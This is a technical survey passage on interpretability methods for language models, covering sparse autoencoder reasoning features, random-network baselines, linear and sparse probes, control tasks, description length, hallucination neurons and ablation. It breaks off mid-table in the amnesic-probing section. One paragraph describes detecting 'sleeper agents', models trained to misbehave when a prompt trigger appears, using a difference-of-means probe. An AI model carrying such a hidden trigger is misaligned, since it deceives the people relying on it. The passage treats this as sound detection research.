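Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing texts that reason step by step with ordinary text. But step-by-step reasoning also contains many instances of "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words. In each of their 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general web text. They identified the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, and inserted a few of them into web text without reasoning. They measured the effect by Cohen's $d$,

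$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}} - \bar a_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

where each $\bar a$ is the average over texts of the feature's peak activation and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. If the average rises from 2 to 4 and the standard deviation is 2, then $d = 1$.

The insertions had at least a small effect ($d$ of at least 0.2) on 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination, and a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8) on 23 to 66 per cent. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest effect for each feature, which raises all these figures.

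They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. For each feature, the model generated a hypothesis about what it detects and possible counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. These were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above half its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

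This is a severe test because Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature, and few detectors would survive that many targeted attempts. The failures show that no single feature was a reliable detector of reasoning, but the features may still carry some information about it.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might capture the word rather than the reasoning. The sparsity penalty $\alpha$ removes any feature weaker than $\alpha/2$. Suppose the word "wait" has a strength of 0.5 along one direction. The rest of what distinguishes reasoning has a total strength of 1, but it varies with the wording and is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, so each has a strength of 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the SAE keeps the word at a reduced strength of 0.3 and removes the other 100 parts, although their combined strength was twice the word's original strength. Ma and colleagues prove a version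 of this for random variation, in an idealised SAE with exactly one feature for each direction.

### What a word-driven feature can still carry

A feature that responds to a word may also track how the word is used. Suppose a feature has strength 1 at "wait" in "wait for the bus" and strength 3 at "wait" when a writer abandons a line of argument. Inserting "wait" into ordinary text would raise the feature from 0 to 1, so it would count as word-driven, but the difference between 1 and 3 is information about reasoning. Detecting that difference requires comparing the feature's strength at the same word in both contexts.

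In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report features in Gemma 2 2B whose strength depends on the distance from the last line break, a purely surface property. But adding extra line breaks as formatting did not affect these features, which suggests that they track real paragraph boundaries.

Other features in the same model seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs, a language model could usually match the result to examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, it classified 53 to 80 per cent of cases as unclear. A single label for all texts could not describe these features, even if the model uses them consistently within each text.

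Defenders can also argue that single features at single tokens are the wrong unit of analysis. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained chunk-level SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens. One version reconstructs the average of its own chunk. Another predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which rewards information that two passages share even when their wording differs.

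Wang and colleagues chose one feature for each of several kinds of reasoning and tested it on passages rewritten to remove cue words. One kind was backtracking, which can be expressed without the cue word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The feature from the SAE that reconstructs its own chunk still detected 66 per cent of the rewritten backtracking passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5 per cent. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8 per cent of the chunk-level features represented a stable concept that no surface rule explained, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary token-level SAE. The chunk-level SAE that predicts the neighbouring chunk was better at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent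 for the best token-level SAE.

So the activations did contain information about backtracking beyond the usual words, which the token-level features had not captured. This means that failing to find a single feature for an abstraction is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Chunk-level SAEs help little with variable types, though, because even 32 tokens of code can contain several variables of different types, and averaging mixes them.

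Groups of features may also reflect meaning that single features don't. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study on the forum LessWrong, used 241 sets of texts, each expressing roughly the same content in different forms, such as a formula and its description in words. In both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, the features most specific to one form were mostly different from those specific to another. But across all features, texts with the same content had more similar feature strengths than texts with different content. Some of that similarity may come from shared words, since a formula and its description can contain the same numbers.

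### Averaging away the words

The opposite approach is to collect many texts that share one property and average their activations, so that their other differences tend to cancel out. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, did this for about 2,000 short English sentences in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters.

For each sentence, they computed two averages, which they call centroids. The syntactic centroid averages other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these include "We can barely see the stars". The semantic centroid averages translations of the sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They then removed the part of the sentence's activation $X$ that lies along a centroid $S$:

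$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\, S$$

For example, if $X = (3, 1)$ and $S = (1, 1)$, the part of $X$ along $S$ is $(2, 2)$, and the remainder, $(1, -1)$, is at right angles to $S$.

Acevedo and colleagues checked what was left with two tasks. In one, a linear classifier had to identify the sequence of parts of speech. In the other, the sentence's English paraphrase had to be among the three nearest of all the paraphrases. The results are for the best layer in each case:

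| Removed from the activation | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic centroid of a random sentence | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Semantic centroid of a random sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing a centroid mainly affects its own task, and removing one from an unrelated sentence has little effect. Removing the semantic centroid makes English paraphrases harder to match, even though it is an average of Turkish, Chinese and Arabic sentences, which contain hardly any English words. This is good evidence of a signal that doesn't depend on shared vocabulary. Removing the syntactic centroid, however, may also remove some information about vocabulary, because sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech tend to share small words in the same places, such as "the"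 before the last noun.

The separation is also incomplete. Removing the semantic centroid still leaves two thirds of the paraphrases in the top three. In another test, which compares sentences' nearest neighbours in activation space, removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases less similar, while removing the semantic centroid barely changed syntactic similarity. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes some information that matters for meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. This doesn't fit easily with the rise from 0.85 to 0.90 in the table, which they don't explain. The two centroids together account for at most about 40 per cent of the squared length of the activations, so a cluster may depend on meaning that neither captures.

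The same subtraction could test a cluster by removing the average for texts with the same words or format. If the cluster's members no longer group together, the shared words or format explained the grouping. Otherwise, it needs another explanation.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about programs or truth. If the same analysis finds equally good clusters in it, training cannot have produced them.

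Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used SAEs to compare trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with several random versions of each. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained token vectors but randomised everything after them. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in new examples had activated the feature. The AUROC for these judgments was similar for the trained and random versions of the largest model, but the gap was wider for the smallest.

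A further control by Heap and colleagues suggests why, because scores fell to near chance when they replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. In an ordinary random network, the word "small" starts from the same vector each time, and although random layers scramble that vector, "small" can still be told apart from other words. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "small" in a network that has never learned what the word means.

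A feature's label can describe a shared meaning when its top examples share only a word or part of one. For one random network, the explanation of a feature began "Adjectives describing size", but all three of its top examples were the word "small". Another feature's label was about individuals or entities with authority over something, but its top examples all contained "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the Starkville orchestra.

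The best reply comes from the same study. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The trained model also had features that were spread over many tokens and still matched their explanations well. High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, since the noise control had high entropy too, but the combination is something that training seems to produce.

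The similar scores may also be largely due to language itself, where a single word often stands for a concept. In chess, by contrast, the concept of a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, has no token of its own. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline they froze the feature directions at random values, in another they froze the weights that determine when features are active, and in a third they kept the directions close to their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In a separate test on artificial data with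 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The SAEs mostly found the features that were active most often, so a rare property could be missing from the dictionary before clustering begins.

One of these baselines keeps each direction close to its random initial value, but it can still learn a great deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

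### Testing a "string-valued variable" cluster

Suppose clustering the SAE features of a code model groups 12 features that are active on lines such as `title = "Emma"` and `city = "Oslo"`, and somebody labels the cluster "variables that hold strings". Before writing any test programs, the researcher should fix the layer, the members of the cluster and the way to score it. A reasonable score is the average activation of the 12 features at `x` in a final line `print(x)`. That line is the same in every program, and by then the model has processed the value. The name `x` doesn't indicate the value's type, and misleading names can be tested separately.

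The next step is to vary the type and the quotation marks independently. The scores below are invented to show two possible outcomes:

| Assignment | Type | Score if the cluster follows type | Score if it follows quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = "41"` | string | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| `x = str(41)` | string | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| `x = int("41")` | integer | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| `x = 41` | integer | 0.1 | 0.1 |

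In the first outcome, strings score 0.7 higher than integers on average, and quotation marks add only 0.1. In the second, strings score only 0.1 higher, and quotation marks add 0.7. A cluster could also show both effects, in which case the defender is right that it still carries information about type even though it responds to quotation marks. The important comparison is between strings and integers when the quotation marks are the same.

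These programs still contain the words `str` and `int`, which a cluster could be following instead. A stricter test uses programs made of the same symbols in a different order:

```python
a = 41
b = "41"
x = a
print(x)
```

```python
a = "41"
b = 41
x = a
print(x)
```

Here `x` is an integer in the first program and a string in the second. A method that only counts symbols must give both programs the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The test set should also include versions with `x = b`, where the types are swapped. Otherwise, a method could get the answer just from quotation marks in the first line.

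The researcher should also run the token-histogram baseline on ordinary programs, with the types taken from running the code. If the cluster reaches an AUROC of 0.95 there and the best histogram cluster reaches 0.94, the 0.95 is almost no evidence that the cluster represents types. The researcher should then repeat the whole procedure, including choosing the best cluster, on several versions of the network with random weights. If their best clusters separate the reordered programs equally well, the result doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

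An AUROC near 0.5 on the reordered programs is the clearest evidence against the label, however high the score on ordinary ones. With 100 independent programs of each type, guessing would give between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95 per cent of cases. The label would still be unsupported if no cluster could pass because the model itself can't follow `x = a`, which can be checked by looking at how the model continues the programs. A cluster that scores 0.95 on ordinary code and 0.53 on the reordered programs may be a good detector of text near quotation marks, and should be labelled as one.

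## Training a probe and ruling out what the probe learned by itself

A cluster of string features might fail on the reordered programs even if the model has computed the types, because the type information could be in features outside the cluster. A researcher with labelled examples can instead train a probe, which searches the whole activation for a combination of numbers that predicts the label.

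### A linear probe from data to score

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They took 50,000 sentences from general text and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. This method needs no human annotators, but the labels are imperfect. A language model judged 93.7 per cent of a sample of the damaged sentences to be ungrammatical.

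The researchers ran each sentence through a language model and recorded the activation at the last token, the only position that has received information from the whole sentence. This token is also usually a punctuation mark, so it reveals little by itself. The probe turns the activation $h$ into a probability that the sentence is grammatical:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

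Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for a damaged one. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, then $p$ is 0.88, which costs 0.13 when the sentence is grammatical and 2.13 when it isn't. The last term discourages large weights, which tend to fit quirks of the training sentences.

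Wang and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and used a held-out fifth of the data to choose the best layer and the best $\alpha$. The middle layers generally did best. The held-out data is therefore no longer a fair test of the chosen probe, because the highest score among thirty layers is partly due to luck. It also contains the same artificial damage as the training data, so a probe that merely detects stray words would also score well.

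Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main test on three collections of sentences that other researchers had built to study grammatical judgements, with errors such as a plural verb after a singular subject. The probes separated good from bad sentences better than the model's own sentence probabilities did. They did worse than the probabilities on pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, as expected if they detect grammar rather than plausibility. The probes also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on English reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for sentence probabilities, and 0.67 on Chinese, against 0.58. The Chinese figure is modest, but shared vocabulary can hardly explain it because English and Chinese have so few words in common.

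### Difference of means, logistic regression and hidden layers

A simpler linear probe needs no training loop. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and uses the result as the direction:

$$u = \bar h_{\text{positive}} - \bar h_{\text{negative}}$$

The score of a new example is $u \cdot h$. Barez and colleagues describe this method working very well on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The direction came from pairs of texts that answered a question about doing something dangerous with either yes or no. Although these texts had nothing to do with the trigger, the direction picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

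The difference of means doesn't account for how much the examples vary within each class. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for integers and 0 for strings. The second reflects the length of the variable's name and varies widely, but in the training set it averages 3 higher for integers by chance. The direction is then $(1, 3)$, which mostly measures length. An integer with a short name, at $(1, -2)$, scores −5, and a string with a long name, at $(0, 4)$, scores 12. Logistic regression would put most of its weight on the first coordinate, which separates the classes without error. But it can also put a large weight on a tiny accidental difference that separates the training examples, which would barely affect the difference of means.

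A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h))$, where softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. It can find properties that no single direction separates, but it can also compute them itself. For example, suppose the activations for the four assignments used earlier to test the string cluster store only two surface features: $q$, which is 1 if the line contains quotation marks, and $c$, which is 1 if it calls a conversion function.

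| Assignment | $q$ | $c$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = "41"` | 1 | 0 | string |
| `x = str(41)` | 0 | 1 | string |
| `x = int("41")` | 1 | 1 | integer |
| `x = 41` | 0 | 0 | integer |

A linear probe can classify at most three of these correctly. A probe with two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(q - c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c - q)$, which is 1 for both strings and 0 for both integers, so it classifies all four correctly. But the model represents only some punctuation and a function call, and the probe computes the type from them.

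### Why more information is not the answer

One might hope to settle the matter by measuring how much information about the property the activations contain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show why that fails. Let $S$ be a text, $R$ its activations and $T$ the property. Processing can lose information about $T$ but never add any, so the activations contain at most as much as the text. If different texts always give different activations, one could in principle reconstruct the text from the activations, so they also contain at least as much:

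$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$$

The two quantities are therefore equal. The assumption is mild because activations take continuous values, so two different texts should very rarely produce exactly the same activations. In a left-to-right model, the same argument applies to the text up to the current token. It also applies to a network with random weights, provided that the network gives different texts different activations.

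Researchers often ask whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. They argue that anyone trying to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. But a perfect probe would then reveal only how well the text determines the property, which is a fact about language rather than the model.

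Their experiments support the point. In eleven languages, they compared BERT's contextual activations with word vectors that stay the same in every context, estimating how much information each carried about grammar. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher in only five languages, because most words have the same part of speech in nearly every context. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent. In some languages, BERT's estimate for parts of speech was lower than that for the fixed vectors, which would be impossible with perfect probes and unlimited data.

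Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't offer a way to measure this. This is also the more relevant question for a hidden abstraction, because Harding argues for simple probes based on what later layers could plausibly extract.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do without help from the property. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence. "Dog" might always be a preposition. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so the probe has to recognise the word from its activation and remember the tag. Selectivity is the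 difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. The small gain on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a form that a linear probe misses. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task, so most of the larger probe's capacity is unnecessary. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, does not reliably help.

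To apply the same comparison to variable types, suppose two probes both predict "integer" or "string" with 90 per cent accuracy. The control task assigns each variable name one of the two labels by a coin toss, and the name keeps that label in every program.

| | Real types | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Probe B | 90 | 60 | 30 |

A probe that memorises a share $m$ of the names and guesses the rest at random scores $m + (1-m)/2$ on the control task. Probe A's control score therefore matches memorising 80 per cent of the names, and probe B's matches memorising 20 per cent. If a name's usual type is correct nine times out of ten, memorising and guessing in these proportions would give A about 82 per cent on the real task but B only 58 per cent. Nearly all of A's accuracy could come from memorised names, but B must be using something else in the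 activations.

This doesn't prove that A used such a list on the real task, because selectivity only measures what a probe can memorise. Nor does it prove that B found the type, since B might be relying on quotation marks, which the control task leaves unchanged. Selectivity helps rule out memorised names, but ruling out quotation marks requires test programs in which they no longer predict the type.

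Each name needs to keep its label. If the researcher tosses a new coin for every occurrence, there is nothing to remember, and both probes score about 50 per cent on new programs. Selectivity is then 40 for both A and B, which is just their accuracy minus a constant. Hewitt and Liang contrast their tasks with completely random labels, which other researchers had used to see whether a neural network could fit noise in its training data. A probe's training accuracy on such labels can reveal its capacity, but its accuracy on held-out data with such labels adds almost nothing to its raw accuracy on the real task. Barez and colleagues define a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, which covers both kinds, so a reported selectivity is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers used.

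A related problem arises with properties of whole sentences, because most sentences occur only once in a dataset. If each sentence gets a random label, a probe again cannot predict the labels on new data. A useful control would have to attach the labels to something that recurs, such as the sentence's subject.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising many words. They also point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language, whereas the control task gives it only one random tag. These are good reasons not to choose a probe by selectivity alone, but they matter less for checking whether a high accuracy could have come from word identity.

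Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on random tags from ELMo's first contextual layer, but about 65 per cent from the second, where word identity seems harder to recover. The first layer was slightly better on real tags, at 97.2 per cent against 96.6, but had lower selectivity, at 26.0 against 31.4. Its lead on real tags may therefore come from easier access to word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48 per cent on such a control task, and questions the assumption that this accuracy comes from the probe alone. Low selectivity can mean that the probe is powerful or that the activations make each word easy to recognise.

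### How many bits the labels cost

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction more directly, as the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver. Both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the shorter the message can be.

In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total is

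$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{J}\ \sum_{i \in \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $J$ is the number of blocks, and $q_j(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$ assigns to the correct label $y_i$ given the activation $h_i$. A label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the probe assigns it probability 0.9, and 1 bit if the probe assigns it probability 0.5.

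Suppose there are 400 labels of two kinds, in blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. With one set of activations, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of about 130 bits. With another set, the probe learns more slowly, and these probabilities are only 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of about 347 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 400 labels, but the labels were much easier to learn from the first set of activations.

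Voita and Titov also use a code that includes the cost of describing the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
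| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the code for the random tags was much longer, because the probe needed far more data to learn them. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten produced a shorter code for the real ones. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

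Description length is also a good way to detect what training contributed. In a second set of experiments, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, and a probe on a version with random weights above the word vectors reached 95.7 per cent. The accuracies differed by only about two points, but the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The code length for the word vectors alone was 462 kilobits, so even random mixing of neighbouring words made the labels much easier to learn. A short code is therefore evidence of a learned representation only if it is shorter than the code for a random network.

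Like selectivity, however, description length cannot rule out surface cues such as quotation marks, which a probe can learn quickly.

### Probes that pick out neurons

An ordinary linear probe gives some weight to nearly every coordinate. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few neurons, to try to locate where in the model a property is represented. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues popularized this method for language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They allowed the probe at most $k$ neurons, varied $k$ from 256 down to 1, and tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models.

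Some single neurons seemed to track a text's language or source. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, so it cannot simply be detecting the word. However, the surrounding syntax makes the language easy to recognise.

The choice of negative examples strongly affects what such a probe finds. In Gurnee and colleagues' example of a search for a "politician" neuron, a neuron for people in general will do well if the negative examples are random words, and a neuron for anything political will do well if they are names of other people. They also found a neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). In a larger sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which had been too rare among the negative examples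 to affect the score.

There are too many possible groups of neurons to test them all, so many researchers use an L1 penalty. They replace the squared penalty on the probe's weights with the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights form the selected group.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used this method to look for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are false. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output while a model answered trivia questions. In Gemma-3-4B, about one neuron in 10,000 was enough to predict false answers with 76.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.0 per cent for the same number of random neurons. Without retraining, the figures for biomedical questions were 71.0 and 56.0 per cent. The method sometimes failed on other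 kinds of question. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions about invented things was 43.1 per cent, below the 50.6 per cent for random neurons. Even where the selected neurons beat random ones, another group might predict false answers just as well.

### Why the selected neurons are not unique

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation $a$, and the best probe needs a total score of $2a$ from them. The weights $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ all give identical predictions and an L1 penalty of 2. If the neurons differ slightly by chance, an L1 probe may put all the weight on whichever predicts slightly better in this sample and drop the other, and slightly different data could reverse the choice. A squared penalty would be 4 for the first two sets of weights and 2 for the third, so the probe would split the weight between the neurons.

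Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether this had happened with the hallucination neurons. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The L1 probe again found small groups of predictive neurons. On general trivia, nine of the model's 348,160 neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811.

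They then checked how distinctive the selected neurons were. They looked for unselected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7. They also repeated the selection on five random resamples of the data and compared the resulting groups by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. Finally, they trained a probe with a squared penalty and took the same number of neurons with the largest weights. For the trivia questions, they did these checks on a second run of the experiment, which had selected ten neurons.

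| Questions | Neurons selected | Those with a close match outside the group | Jaccard across resamples | Also selected with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close match that the probe had left out. Two groups of ten neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share about six. Cavus and colleagues treat values below 0.7 as a warning, which is strict for very small groups, since two groups of four that share three neurons reach only 0.6. But the low overlap with the squared-penalty probe is also a warning sign.

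The clearest evidence that different neurons carry overlapping information comes from transfer between datasets. The neurons selected for web searches and those selected for biomedical questions had none in common, yet the probe trained on web searches reached an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical questions. The selection isn't arbitrary, however, because trivia and biomedical questions shared four selected neurons, which would almost never happen if the probe picked at random from 348,160. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes do detect hallucinations, but that the selected neurons are representatives of larger correlated groups and not the only neurons that carry the signal.

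Even if a probe selects much the same coordinates on every run, they may not be the only ones that carry the information. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) used an L1 probe to find the coordinates of BERT's activations that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. Across 15 runs for each of six text generators, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity between 0.67 and 0.76. Part of this stability comes from the overlap in training data, since any two runs shared about three quarters or more of their texts. When the researchers replaced the selected coordinates with their average values, a probe on all 9,216 coordinates lost little accuracy, so the other coordinates carried most of the same information.

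Wang and colleagues found that about ten coordinates that an L1 probe had selected from all layers were enough for a good grammaticality probe, but random sets of the same size also did better than guessing. A comparison with random neurons can show that a selected group is informative, but not that it is the only one. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeatedly removing the selected neurons and refitting the probe to find the ones it passed over. If a second group predicts types equally well, a researcher can still use the first to detect types, but shouldn't call it "the type neurons".

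## Ablation, patching and steering as tests of use

A probe can predict a variable's type from information in the activations that no later layer uses. To test whether the model depends on the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations while the model runs and compare the outputs with and without the change.

### Removing a neuron or a direction

The simplest change is to ablate a single neuron. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many inputs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7 for integers and 5 for strings. Zero ablation gives the later layers a value they have never received, which may be enough to make the output worse. Mean ablation sets the activation to 6, which removes the difference between the types but stays close to the usual values. Damage from mean ablation is therefore better evidence that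 the difference between 5 and 7 matters. It doesn't show what the model uses the difference for, since a polysemantic neuron also responds to things other than types.

If the property corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher can remove it with the same subtraction that Acevedo and colleagues applied to their centroids, and then let the model continue from the changed activation:

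$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much to remove, and $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for an integer and −1 for a string, and the second is 1 for a long variable name and −1 for a short one. Fully removing $v = (1, 0)$ turns an integer with a short name, $(1, -1)$, into $(0, -1)$. A string with a short name also becomes $(0, -1)$, so the activation no longer distinguishes the two types but still encodes the name's length.

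In practice, a probe learns the direction from data. If integers happened to have longer names in the training programs, it might learn $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ instead. Removing that direction turns the integer with the short name into $(0.84, -1.12)$ and a string with a long name into $(-0.84, 1.12)$, which are still easy to tell apart. A new linear probe could classify three of the four combinations of type and length correctly.

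Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with such leftovers by repeating the removal. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, trains another probe on what is left, and stops when a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round removes the only direction left, so all four vectors become $(0, 0)$ and the name's length is lost along with the type.

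LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) works in one step. If two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can reach a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores the activation and always predicts the class frequencies. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. If the four combinations are equally common, it removes exactly the first coordinate. But it doesn't remove nonlinear information. In the earlier example where the activations stored only quotation marks and conversion calls, strings and integers both average $(0.5, 0.5)$, so LEACE would change nothing, even though a probe with two hidden units classifies every line correctly.

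Even a clean removal needs comparisons to rule out general damage to the model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They removed the direction between the average text token and the average image token while the model answered text-only questions. Accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on navigation questions but rose by 5.6 on logical expressions, and none of 101 random directions matched this contrast, so general damage would not explain it. It is still unclear what the direction represents, since text and images differ in many ways besides spatial content.

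### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to compare how well a property can be decoded with how much a model depends on it. They removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final activations and counted how often the output layer still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in this experiment, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The accuracies below are percentages.

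| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
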